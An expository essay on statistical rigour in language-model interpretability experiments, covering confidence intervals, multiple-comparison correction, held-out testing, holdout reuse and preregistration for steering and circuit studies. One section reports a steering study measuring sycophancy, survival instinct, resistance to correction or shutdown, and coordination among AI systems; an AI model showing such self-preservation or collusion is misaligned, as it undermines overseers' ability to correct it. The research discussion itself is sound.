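A p-value tells the researcher whether an effect is likely to be luck, but she often wants to know how large the effect is. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies confidence intervals to intervention experiments for this purpose. Before computing one, the researcher has to state exactly what average she is estimating. She specifies the population of prompts $\mathcal{D}$, the population of interventions $\Pi$, and a score $Y$ between 0 and 1. Her target, or estimand, is then

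$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,]$$

which is the average score over prompts $X$ and interventions $I$ drawn from those populations.

The choice of $\Pi$ can change the result substantially. Asiaee took a small network that recognises handwritten digits and removed half of the 512 units in one layer, keeping those whose activations varied most. To test whether the smaller network worked like the original, Asiaee replaced the activations of some of the remaining units in both networks with their values from another image, then checked whether the two networks' predictions still matched. The predictions matched 99% of the time when each unit was replaced with probability 0.1, and 69% of the time when the probability was 0.5. Reporting either number as the network's "fidelity" without the replacement probability would be misleading.

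Once she has fixed the estimand, the researcher draws $n$ prompts and interventions at random and averages the scores. The simplest interval, from Hoeffding's inequality, assumes only that the draws are independent and the scores lie between 0 and 1. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the true average with probability $1-\delta$, she needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

A margin of 0.1 at 95% confidence requires $3.69/0.02$, or 185 prompts. With 20 prompts, the same formula gives a margin of ±0.30, so if a feature made the model hedge on half of them, the true hedging rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

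If she wants all 10,000 intervals to be correct at once, she can use Bonferroni and replace $\delta$ with 0.05/10,000. The logarithm rises from 3.69 to 12.90, so she needs 645 prompts per feature. For a million features, she would need 876 per feature. The number of candidates has little effect because it appears only inside the logarithm, whereas halving the margin of error requires four times as many prompts.

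Testing 10,000 features on 645 prompts each still requires 6.45 million steered outputs, compared with 200,000 in the original search. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it allows for the most variable scores possible. But it shows that 20 prompts are far too few to measure an effect precisely, even for a researcher who tested only one feature.

### Watching the results come in

Hoeffding's interval is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of prompts in advance. If she checks the result after every prompt and stops when she likes it, each check is another opportunity for a good-looking interval to arise by chance. In the earlier example, stopping after 10 prompts if 4 had passed increased the number of false discoveries from 4 to 129.

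A confidence sequence solves this by giving an interval after every prompt, with a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true value. She can then stop whenever she wants. The simplest way to build one is to divide the 5% error probability, $\delta$, among all the possible stopping points, giving the $n$th interval a share of $6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$. These shares add up to $\delta$ over infinitely many prompts. However, a margin of 0.1 now takes 889 prompts instead of 185.

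Asiaee gets much better results from a method based on betting. A hypothetical gambler starts with 1 euro and bets that the true average isn't $m$. After each score $Y_t$, her money is multiplied by $1+\lambda_t(Y_t-m)$, where she chooses the stake $\lambda_t$ before seeing the score. If the true average is $m$, the game is fair, and by Ville's inequality the probability that she ever reaches 20 euros is at most 1 in 20. So if she reaches 20 euros, the researcher can rule out $m$ with 95% confidence. The confidence interval at any moment contains every value of $m$ against which the gambler has not yet reached 20 euros.

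This works well when the scores barely vary. Suppose every score is 0.972, and the gambler bets against an average of 0.90 with a stake of 0.5, the maximum in Asiaee's version. Her money grows by 3.6% with each score, so she reaches 20 euros after 85 scores. Hoeffding's margin depends only on the number of scores, so consistent scores don't make it smaller.

Asiaee tested both methods on circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where each circuit was a set of attention heads. To score a circuit, Asiaee ran the model on a corrupted prompt and patched in the heads' activations from the intact prompt. A score of 0 means the patch restored none of the model's preference for the correct name, and 1 means it restored all of it. The experiment was limited to 2,000 samples per circuit.

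| Heads in the circuit | Average score | Samples to certify at least 0.90, Hoeffding | Samples to certify at least 0.90, betting | Samples to certify at least 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | over 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | over 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

A method certifies a score when the lower end of its interval reaches that score. For the 13-head circuit, betting needed 102 samples and Hoeffding needed 1,875. Neither method certified 0.90 for any circuit in fewer than 100 samples, which is several times the 16 to 20 prompts common in steering experiments.

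These are favourable cases, since researchers already knew that the circuits mattered for this task and all the scores were close to 1. Scores for a moderate steering effect would vary more, and betting would save less. Asiaee also certifies the average of clipped scores, in which a patch that pushed the model past its normal preference counts as 1 and one that made it worse than the corrupted run counts as 0.

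The intervals in the table also apply to one circuit at a time. A researcher who compares many circuits and reports the best still has to correct for the search, and Asiaee suggests dividing δ by the number of candidates. With 10,000 candidates, the gambler would need 200,000 euros instead of 20. If every score were 0.972, reaching that amount would take her about 345 samples instead of 85.

Asiaee cautions that a certified score doesn't show that the researcher chose a meaningful metric or that the explanation is right. For example, the 3-head and 13-head circuits both reach 0.90, but the certificate doesn't show which one better explains how the model identifies the indirect object.

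### Correlated features may not work as interventions

Researchers often correct for multiple comparisons when they look for features that correlate with a behaviour, and then intervene on the features that survive. Guo and colleagues show that the correction doesn't carry over to the intervention step.

Suppose a model has two internal numbers that are always equal on ordinary text, $h_1 = h_2$, and its output is $h_2$. Then $h_1$ correlates perfectly with the output, and the correlation will be significant in any sample, after any correction, and on any number of new prompts. But changing $h_1$ alone does not change the output.

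Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Ordinary prompts show how a model responds to the activations they produce, but an intervention can push the activations in a direction along which they never varied. Another model could give identical outputs on all the ordinary prompts and respond to the push in the opposite way. Every statistic computed from the observed activations and outputs, such as a correlation, a p-value or a probe's weight, would be the same for both models. So none of these statistics can determine the size or even the sign of the intervention's effect without further assumptions about the model.

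They also checked whether steering pushes in unexplored directions. For the typical feature, more than 99.9% of the push lay outside the range of variation they had observed. This figure is so high partly because they grouped the prompts by task, answer and length, with at most eleven prompts in each group. Eleven points can vary along at most ten directions, out of hundreds or thousands. A much larger sample of prompts would cover more of the space. The proof also doesn't show that correlations will mislead in practice.

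Their experiments provide better evidence of that. They used 11 tasks and four models, and selected features with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5%, based on how strongly the features' activity was associated with the correct answer. They then ablated the selected features one at a time on held-out prompts and compared two ways of predicting what would happen. One was a probe that estimated from ordinary prompts how the answer's probability varied with the feature. The other used the model's gradient,

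$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

where $H$ is the activations, $\Delta(H)$ is the change the intervention makes to them, and $\nabla F$ is the direction in which the log-probability of the answer rises fastest. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely.

| Model | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|
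| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

Random guessing would be right half the time, so the probe's results need explaining. The probe used only the last token, where many of the features were never active. It predicted no change for those features, and Guo and colleagues counted that prediction as wrong. They also excluded ablations that had no effect, for which predicting no change would have been right.

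The steering experiments are a fairer test of the probe. In these, Guo and colleagues chose the features with the largest probe weights and pushed the activations a small distance at the last token. The gradient predicted the right sign for all 380 combinations of feature and task. The probe predicted the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of them, depending on the model, and typically overestimated the effect more than a hundredfold.

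Features that pass a properly corrected correlation test can still have little effect, or the opposite effect from the one expected, when someone intervenes on them. Even with perfect knockoffs, Enkhbayar's 10% limit would therefore apply only to false claims of association. Enkhbayar acknowledges that associated features may not be causally important.

A researcher can still use correlations to draw up a shortlist, but the p-values she corrects should come from the intervention she plans to report, as they do in the hedging example. The gradient can improve the shortlist and takes only one extra backward pass per prompt. However, it describes the effect of small pushes, so the effect of strong steering has to be tested directly. When Guo and colleagues increased the push to five times a feature's highest observed activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half for about two-thirds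 of the features they had selected by association.

### Attempts nobody recorded

All these procedures require the researcher to know what she tried. Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg need the number of tests, minP needs a list of analyses to repeat, and knockoffs need the full set of candidate features.

A small undercount may do little harm. If the researcher tried six coefficients for each of the 10,000 features but counted only the features, she ran 60,000 tests and corrected for 10,000. With a bar of 11 passes, the expected number of useless successes rises from 0.007 to 0.04. The harm is much greater if she screened all 10,000 features, wrote down only the forty that looked promising, and corrected for forty. The Bonferroni threshold is then 0.00125, which a feature can meet with 8 passes. About 4 useless features will do so, as many as if she had never raised the bar, even though she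 can truthfully report that she corrected for forty comparisons.

A count of tests leaves out the forking choices that Gelman and Loken describe, because the researcher runs only one analysis. Mandl and colleagues recognise that researchers can fool themselves and forget some of their tests, and suggest combining minP with a plan of all the analyses, registered before anyone sees a result. Readers of a finished paper usually have only the author's count and can't check it against the abandoned experiments.

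## Do held-out prompts remove the effect of the search?

A test on fresh prompts doesn't depend on the author's count. Suppose the researcher freezes the winning intervention before she runs it on held-out prompts, drawn at random from the same population as the selection set. Call her chosen candidate $\hat c$, its true success rate $\theta(\hat c)$, and its success rate on the held-out prompts $\hat\theta_H(\hat c)$. Whatever the selection set $S$ contained,

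$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat\theta_H(\hat c)\mid S\right]=\theta(\hat c)$$

The held-out prompts had no influence on which candidate the researcher chose, so luck is no more likely to inflate that candidate's score on them than any other's. She has one claim to test, so a 5% threshold gives a 5% risk of a false positive whether she tried ten candidates or ten million. Readers no longer need to know how many experiments she abandoned, but they have to trust that she used the held-out prompts only once.

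### Retesting the hedging features

The search covered 10,000 features, 50 of them real. About 43 real features and 4 useless ones got at least 8 passes out of 20. The researcher now runs those 47 on 20 new prompts.

| Passes required on the new prompts | Useless features left | Real features left |
|---|---|---|
| No second test | 4.1 | 43.4 |
| 5 of 20 | 0.2 | 43.1 |
| 8 of 20 | 0.002 | 37.7 |

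A threshold of 5 would be too low for the original search, because a useless feature reaches it 4.3% of the time and about 430 of them would pass. With only four useless features left in the second test, the same threshold removes nearly all of them and almost no real ones. The second test needs 940 steered outputs, compared with 200,000 for the search.

She can also apply Bonferroni to the second test alone. She then corrects for 47 tests instead of 10,000, so a threshold of 8 is strict enough. She keeps about 38 real features, compared with 21 when she corrected the original search.

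She can do better still by lowering the search's bar to 6, which lets through about 49 real features and 112 useless ones. If she then runs these 161 on 40 new prompts each and requires 12 passes, she keeps nearly all 49 real features and expects 0.04 useless ones to remain. This takes about 206,000 outputs in total. Running every feature on 40 prompts and applying Bonferroni found about as many real features but took 400,000 outputs.

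The second test also removes the winner's curse, so the best real feature's score would fall from about 15 to about 10. But if she picks the best of the 43 on the new prompts and reports its score from those same prompts, the score would be inflated to about 15 again. To avoid this, she can test that feature on a third set of prompts or report the average for all 43.

Splitting the data also leaves less text for testing, which is a particular problem for rare features. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) divided 1,200 text sequences into three parts, using 60% to train the SAE, 20% to select features and 20% to test them. In the first attempt, the top tokens of the twelve most selective features occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few for an intervention experiment.

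### Freezing the intervention before the test

Raj carefully separated these stages in a single-author preprint on contrastive steering, which adds a difference-in-means vector. The study covers four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, preferring immediate rewards, and coordinating with other AI systems. Each question offers two answers, and the score is the probability the model gives to the one that shows the behaviour.

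Raj divided the questions for each behaviour into three sets, with 900, 300 and 300 questions for sycophancy and as few as 204, 68 and 68 for corrigibility. The procedure had four steps:

1. Build a vector at every layer from the first set.
2. Choose a layer using the second set. Raj tried coefficients of −1 and 1 at every layer, then nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at the nine layers around the best one.
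3. At the chosen layer, find the coefficient with the largest effect that doesn't damage the model too much. The damage limit was a loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of three general tests (MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag), and the lower end of the confidence interval had to stay within it.
4. Freeze everything, then measure the behaviour on the third set and the damage on new questions from the general tests. If an intervention fails, report the failure and don't choose another.

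In a model with 32 layers, the second step covers 118 different settings for each behaviour, which gives many chances for a setting to win by luck. Raj selected 109 different interventions across both steering directions and all three damage limits. Their average gain was 12.5 percentage points on the questions used to choose them and 12.4 on the test questions, so the average shrinkage was under 1% of the effect. Individual gains rose or fell by 1.9 points on average.

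Under Hu and Tang's formula, the exaggeration is small when candidates' true effects differ by much more than the measurement error. That probably explains Raj's result. He measured each setting with dozens or hundreds of questions, used probabilities instead of passes and failures, and compared layers and strengths whose true effects differ. The damage limit may also have helped, because it often ruled out the coefficient with the highest behaviour score. A search through thousands of SAE features with 20 prompts each has none of these advantages, so the scores of the features it selects should fall more on held-out prompts.

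Raj instead emphasises the rank correlation of 0.945 between the gains on the two sets of questions. This shows that interventions with large gains on one set tended to have large gains on the other, but not whether the gains shrank. If three interventions had gains of 30, 20 and 10 points in the search and 15, 10 and 5 in the test, the rank correlation would be 1 even though every gain had halved. Mixing behaviours and models that differ greatly in how easy they are to steer also raises the correlation. The two averages are much better evidence that the winner's curse was small.

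The damage limits held up less well than the behavioural effects.

| Permitted loss on the general tests | Interventions tested | Behavioural effect confirmed | Damage limit met again | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

With a 1-point limit, the best permitted coefficient was zero in 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction, which left 24 interventions to test. A search for the strongest permitted intervention will often stop close to the limit, where a few different answers on new questions are enough to cross it. Raj notes that crossing the limit doesn't prove real damage, because the confidence intervals are wide compared with 1 point.

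Raj then compared each frozen intervention with 20 directions from each of three control families, all on the test questions.

| Control | Average gain of the controls | Interventions above the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | 0.1 points | 105 of 109 |
| Random, same effect on unrelated prompts | 0.3 points | 92 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.1 points | 79 of 109 |

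The averages make the controls look weaker than they are. A random or shuffled vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so strong positive and negative effects can cancel out. In the last column, which is more informative, the shuffled labels were again the hardest control to beat. In Llama 3.1, only 17 of 32 interventions beat them. The other 15 may still have captured the behaviour, because some shuffled vectors may be near-copies of the original, as Luo and colleagues found.

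### A split that leaked

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, used a less strict split. They tested whether existing vectors for roles such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate reduce sycophancy as effectively as a vector built for that purpose. They used two open models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, and 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion. For each vector, they tried eight coefficients on half of the questions and chose the one whose effect differed most from the average effect of ten random vectors. They did this for five random splits, then tested the most often chosen coefficient on three sets of 150 questions.

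Within each split, the tuning and test questions were separate. But when the team reconstructed the splits, they found that 19, 18 and 22 questions in the three test sets had also appeared in the tuning half of another split, so only 85% to 88% of each test set was fully held out. The team hasn't measured the effect of this leak. It is probably small, because the leaked questions could influence only the choice among eight coefficients. The three test sets must also overlap with each other, since they have 450 places in total and there are only 300 questions. Passing all three is therefore weaker evidence than passing three independent tests.

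All three roles passed on every test set in both models, after a Holm correction for 11 vectors in Gemma and 14 in Qwen. But these tests compared each vector with no steering, so they don't show that the direction mattered. In Gemma, the roles reduced the sycophancy score by 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations more than the average random vector. In Qwen, random vectors reduced it too, and the roles reduced it by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations more. Kelkar and colleagues accept that part of the effect in Qwen may come from disturbing the model in any direction. They didn't test the difference from random vectors for significance. With only ten random vectors, the formula from Méloux and colleagues can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09.

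### Using the held-out prompts again

Suppose the researcher's chosen feature gets 3 passes on the 20 held-out prompts, below her bar of 5. If she changes the layer and tries again on the same prompts, she is using the held-out set as a second selection set. A single useless candidate reaches the bar with probability 4.3%, but if she tries ten unrelated ones, the probability that at least one reaches it is 36%.

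Reusing held-out data can inflate a score even when the researcher never uses that data to choose the best-scoring candidate. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated 10,000 random variables and a random yes-or-no label for each of 20,000 cases. They used half of the cases for training and held out the rest. They kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. Then they combined the best 500 into a classifier, which reached over 63% accuracy on the same held-out cases, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data.

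The size of this error follows from a short calculation. About 32% of random variables pass the requirement on the training half, and 16% of those also pass on the held-out half with the same sign, which leaves about 500. In the held-out half, each has an average correlation with the label of about 0.015. Adding 500 of them gives a total of about 7.6 in the right direction, with a typical spread of $\sqrt{500}$, or 22.4. The classifier is therefore right with probability

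$$\Phi\left(\frac{7.6}{22.4}\right)\approx 0.63$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. None of the variables predicts anything, but 500 tiny pieces of luck add up. A steering researcher could make the same mistake by testing features on held-out prompts, adding the successful ones together into one vector, and reporting that vector's effect on the same prompts.

Dwork and colleagues designed a program called Thresholdout that lets researchers reuse a held-out set. The researcher can see the training data but must send every question about the held-out data through the program:

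1. She submits a quantity she wants to know, such as the accuracy of a classifier.
2. The program computes it on both sets. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added to the threshold, it returns the training result.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out result with noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget runs out, it returns nothing more.

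When the training result is close to the held-out result, the researcher learns only that they are close. She gets a number from the held-out set only when she has overfitted, and the noise hides the details of individual cases. She therefore learns too little about the held-out data to fit her next choice to it. In the random-label experiment, with a threshold of 0.04, the program's estimates stayed close to 50%.

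The method needs far more data than steering researchers usually have. The paper's main theorem requires about 1.4 million held-out cases to get within 0.1 of the truth for 100 questions, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. The proof is very conservative. Dwork and colleagues used weaker settings that worked with 10,000 cases in their experiment, but even that is far more than 20 prompts.

Fresh prompts are usually the simpler solution, because interpretability researchers don't have to recruit new people as psychologists do and can often write or generate another hundred prompts in an afternoon. When Hu and Tang's prompt-optimisation loops reused 16 questions, the average exaggeration grew from about 9 points in the first round to 13.6 after 11 to 20 rounds. Scoring the original and current instructions on 64 questions that played no part in selection removed the bias on average, though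 individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### Prompts from the same template

Held-out prompts are less useful if they are nearly the same as the prompts used for selection. Researchers often generate prompts by filling in templates such as "When will the ___ reopen?" If they split the finished prompts at random, "When will the bridge reopen?" may end up in the selection set and "When will the library reopen?" in the held-out set.

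Take an extreme case. The researcher's 20 selection prompts come from four templates, five from each, and a feature always gets the same verdict on all five. A useless feature still has a 10% chance of passing on any one template, but it now needs only two lucky templates to reach 8 passes. The probability of that is

$$1-0.9^4-4\times0.1\times0.9^3\approx 0.052$$

so about 520 of the 9,950 useless features pass the search, instead of 4. If the held-out prompts use the same four templates, every one of the 520 passes again. With four new templates, about 27 would pass. Real prompts from one template won't agree so perfectly, but the example shows why researchers should assign whole templates to one set or the other. Kelkar and colleagues followed the same principle with a smaller kind of duplicate. They showed each question with its two answers in both orders, because Gemma preferred option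 A 93% of the time, and they always kept both versions in the same half.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites Tan and colleagues, who found that steering often generalises poorly even to slightly reworded prompts. A researcher who tests only on other prompts from the same template would miss this problem.

### The same judge for both sets

Testing on new prompts, however many, doesn't correct a mistake in the scoring. Suppose a researcher's program counts an answer as hedging if it contains the word "may", capitalized or not. It will count "It reopens in May" as hedging. A feature that makes the model mention spring months could pass the search, the held-out test and a replication by another team using the same program.

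Kelkar and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested whether their steered models still answered 16 simple factual questions correctly. Keyword scoring gave the Judge vector 14 out of 16 and the vector built for sycophancy only 9, which seemed to show a clear advantage for the role. But the scorer had marked an answer agreeing that 2 + 2 = 4 as hedging, and correct chemistry answers as refusals because they contained "As an AI". When an AI reviewer graded the facts instead, both vectors got 16 out of 16. The grading was not blind to the vector, and nobody checked it independently, but the mistakes it corrected are obvious.

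A judge that is too lenient in general also weakens both tests. With a background rate of 20%, about 10 of the 320 useless features that pass the search score at least 8 out of 20 on new prompts, and about 118 score at least 5.

A similar problem arises when economists and others use a statistical model to predict what would happen under each of several policies, choose the one with the best prediction, and use a model again to estimate its benefit. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that fitting the two models on separate data doesn't reliably remove the false gains, because the second model can repeat the errors of the first. A judge model scores outputs that exist instead of predicting outcomes nobody observed, but it can repeat its errors in the same way. A researcher should therefore read some of the held-out outputs herself or use a different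 kind of judge for the final test.

### Many tests with one reported

A researcher can use a clean held-out set for every behaviour she studies and still produce a false discovery by choosing which behaviour to write about. If she runs 20 separate studies of behaviours that her method can't change, and tests each one once at the 5% level, the probability that at least one gives a significant result is 64%. That study would look well designed to someone who read it without knowing about the others.

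Raj avoids this by reporting every model, behaviour and direction. With the 3-point limit, 48 of 55 behavioural effects were confirmed on the test questions. If none had been real, about one to three would have been confirmed by chance, so the overall result is very hard to attribute to luck. If the preprint had described only one of the 48, readers couldn't have made this calculation.

Kelkar and colleagues dropped four conditions from their main analysis but published the results in an appendix. Two of these, the Scientist and Contrarian roles, reduced sycophancy in Gemma when the team steered towards the role and in Qwen when the team steered away from it. The Qwen result fits poorly with the idea that adopting a critical role makes a model less sycophantic, but a reader of the main results alone would see three critical roles that all work in the same direction. The team dropped Contrarian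 partly because a related vector had failed a significance test. They acknowledge that narrowing the conditions introduced researcher degrees of freedom.

### Prompts unlike those in use

A held-out test estimates the effect on the population the prompts came from. Users may ask the model about other subjects, and they rarely ask it to choose between two prepared answers. Raj tested both differences.

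To test the vectors on a new subject, he built sycophancy vectors from questions about language-technology research and tried them on political questions, then did the reverse, keeping the earlier layers and coefficients. The effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 cases but was statistically clear in only 9. In the nine cases where steering had clearly worked on the original subject, the median effect on the new subject was 46.5% as large. Individual cases varied widely. The gain from one Llama 3.1 vector fell from 26.4 points to 7.0, the gain from another vector rose from 3.2 to 8.5, and the effect of one Mistral vector reversed direction. The hallucination vectors did better. Seven of eight had a clear effect in the intended direction on 150 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

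The choice of test dataset can matter more than the choice of steering vector. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studied vectors meant to make models' written reasoning more honest about what influenced their answers. For Qwen-3.5 9B, steering worked consistently only on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where vectors built from any of the datasets worked. A researcher who took both selection and held-out prompts from GPQA would have confirmed the result without learning that it was inconsistent on other datasets.

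Raj also had the models write open-ended answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour, blind to whether the answer came from a steered model.

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
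| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal slightly reduced it, and steering away from hallucination increased it. These averages leave out 12 of the 288 sets of answers, all from Llama 3.1, because at least one answer in each had not finished after 4,096 tokens. Seven of those unfinished answers came from steering away from refusal, and five from steering towards hallucination. Two-choice questions can't reveal this failure because the model never has to finish a sentence.

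## Does preregistration help?

When a paper reports a held-out test, readers usually have only the researcher's word that she fixed the intervention, the metric and the pass mark before she opened the test set. Preregistration also gives them a dated document to compare with the paper.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for studies that use language models as experimental subjects. Researchers record the exact model version, the full prompts, the generation settings and the judge's instructions, and say in advance how they will treat refusals and malformed answers. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried while designing the study. An intervention experiment needs more entries, because the researcher also chooses a direction, a layer and a coefficient. For the hedging feature, a short plan might look like this.

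| The plan fixes | Entry for the hedging claim |
|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B, with a fingerprint of the weights file |
| Direction | One numbered feature from a published layer-15 SAE, scaled to length 1 |
| Where to add it | After layer 15, at every token the model generates |
| Coefficient | 4 |
| Prompts | 100 new questions, no two from the same template and none from a template used in the search |
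| Generation | Temperature 0, at most 128 tokens |
| Metric | Number of answers a named judge model labels as hedging, with its instructions attached |
| Exclusions | None; a garbled answer counts as not hedging |
| Null controls | 99 random directions, each scaled to disturb unrelated prompts as much as the feature does |
| Pass bar | At least 30 of 100 answers hedge, at most four random directions do as well, and at most 5 of 50 answers about arithmetic hedge |
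| After a miss | Report that the claim failed; try no other layer, coefficient or judge on these prompts |
| Search history | 10,000 features tried on 20 prompts, and 47 retested on 20 more |

The bar of 30 allows for a lenient judge. Even if the judge passed 20% of a useless feature's outputs instead of 10%, the feature would reach 30 only about 1% of the time, while a feature that works on half of all prompts would almost always reach it. Allowing up to four of the 99 random directions to match the feature sets the p-value cutoff at 0.05.

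A preregistration can easily omit what the researchers will conclude if a prediction fails, and this entry matters most when the result is disappointing. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) stated beforehand what it would claim after each possible outcome, and ruled out lowering a threshold or adding random seeds later. All three of its first-stage tests failed, and each failure determined the next step. A plan can also contain conditional steps. Vaccaro gives the example of replacing questions with harder ones if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%, which is fine if the researcher writes the rule before seeing the accuracy.

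### A wrong minus sign in five models

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) is a fairly large intervention study that used preregistration. Language models sometimes do a long calculation correctly except for one sign. Qwen-2.5-72B, for example, gave 323 as the determinant of a 4×4 matrix when the answer was 83. Its only mistake was writing a minus where a plus belonged. The team wanted to know where in the network the wrong sign came from, and whether an intervention there could change it.

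They studied five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, determinants and integration by parts. They used 1,000 discovery cases to choose the layers, the direction and the pass thresholds, and kept 2,253 new cases for testing. Both sets included errors and correct solutions. Before testing each model on the new cases, they committed its plan, test cases and chosen layers to git, which keeps a history of changes to files.

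To locate the decision, they replayed each solution up to the sign and read off, layer by layer, which sign the model was leaning towards. In most cases the written sign had its largest lead in the last quarter of the network. They then built a direction from the output weights $W_U$, which convert activations into a score for each token:

$$d = W_U(\text{"}-\text{"}) - W_U(\text{"}+\text{"})$$

After scaling it to length 1 as $\hat d$, they subtracted it from the output $h$ of two late layers:

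$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the part of $h$ that favours minus over plus, and setting $\alpha = 3$ reverses and doubles it. The table shows how often the stronger edit changed a minus to a plus in held-out solutions that contained a sign error.

| Model | Determinant errors with a late decision | Determinant signs flipped | Integration signs flipped |
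|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 17 of 41 (41%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 39 of 114 (34%) | 39 of 56 (70%) |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 5 of 122 (4%) | 3 of 68 (4%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 42 of 121 (35%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |

A random direction of matched size flipped the sign in one of 923 cases, including the discovery data. The minus direction clearly had a specific effect in four of the models. In Phi-4 it had almost no effect, although the decision came as late there as in any other model.

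Agarwal and colleagues explain Phi's resistance with further experiments, labeled exploratory, on the discovery data. On determinants, Phi's wrong sign typically led the right one by 17.8 logits, versus about 5.5 to 7.5 in most of the other models and less in Mistral. The edit roughly halved this lead but rarely reversed it. About fifteen layers contributed to the sign, and the two the team steered supplied only 19% of the total contribution on determinants and 26% on integration. Removing all fifteen contributions reduced the lead by only 1.34 logits on average.

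These figures also cast doubt on calling Phi the "best-localized" model. The team measured localisation by how many errors peaked in the last quarter of the network. Phi ranks first by that measure, but it may rank last if localisation means that a few layers account for most of the effect. The result still shows that a late peak poorly predicts whether an intervention will work.

### The six misses

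The team scored 29 predictions and passed 23. Its appendix lists the other six.

| Model | Prediction | Held-out result | Team's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | At least 50% of errors peak at layer 55 or later | 43% and 40% on the two tasks | Near-miss |
| Gemma | Layers 55 and 58 both favour the written sign | Layer 58 opposed it | Near-miss |
| Gemma | The direction separates minus from plus in a stated order | The order was reversed at layers 58 and 60 | Near-miss |
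| Gemma | Removing the chosen layers together cuts the written sign's lead by at least 1.5 logits and beats random removals in at least 30% of cases | 1.24 logits and 26% | Near-miss |
| Mistral | At least 60% of integration errors peak at layer 30 or later | 56% | Near-miss |
| Qwen | The direction separates minus from plus in a stated order | The order was reversed at layers 75 and 78 | Miss |

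Some of these labels are generous. Gemma and Qwen failed the third prediction in the same way, but only Qwen's failure counts as an outright miss. One of the 23 passes, for steering in Llama, comes from a test the team added after freezing its plan and marked as exploratory. Without it, the count is 22 of 28. However, the headline count excludes a separate plan for integration in Llama, where the results met 11 of 12 criteria.

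The total also mixes strict criteria with easy ones. Under Gemma's plan, steering succeeded if it flipped at least 5% of errors. Phi's plan predicted that steering would fail, and counted any flip rate up to 10% as failure. A flip rate of 7% would therefore have confirmed both predictions. The measured rates by this scoring were 27% and 4%, so the overlap didn't affect either result, but a reader who saw only "23 of 29" wouldn't know the criteria overlapped.

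The preprint gives conflicting accounts of which Gemma layers the team froze in its preregistration. The main text lists layers 58 and 60. The appendix lists layers 55 and 58, and adds that the held-out data later pointed to 58 and 60. If the appendix is right, the Gemma flip rates in the first table are not fully held out, because the team steered layers 58 and 60. The preregistration at least lets readers settle the question by checking the frozen file.

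The average flip rate over all ten combinations of model and task is about 40%, and for Phi it is 4%. If the team had reported only Llama on integration by parts, readers would have seen 13 of 14 errors flipped, a random control that had no effect, and a tidy explanation of where the sign comes from. They would reasonably have concluded that finding the layers gives a researcher almost complete control over the sign. Even for Llama on this task, 13 of 14 is consistent with a true flip rate as low as 66%.

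The direction removes minus signs whether or not they belong there. When the team applied the edit to determinants that Llama had solved correctly, 131 of 138 correct minus signs became wrong. A paper limited to errors would not have shown this, and the team might also have concluded that the edit repairs mistakes.

Preregistering a separate plan for each model helped, because the Phi test had its own thresholds and its own line on the scorecard. But the team set its thresholds using the discovery data, so it was probably predicting that a failure it had already seen would happen again.

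### Do researchers who preregister report more failures?

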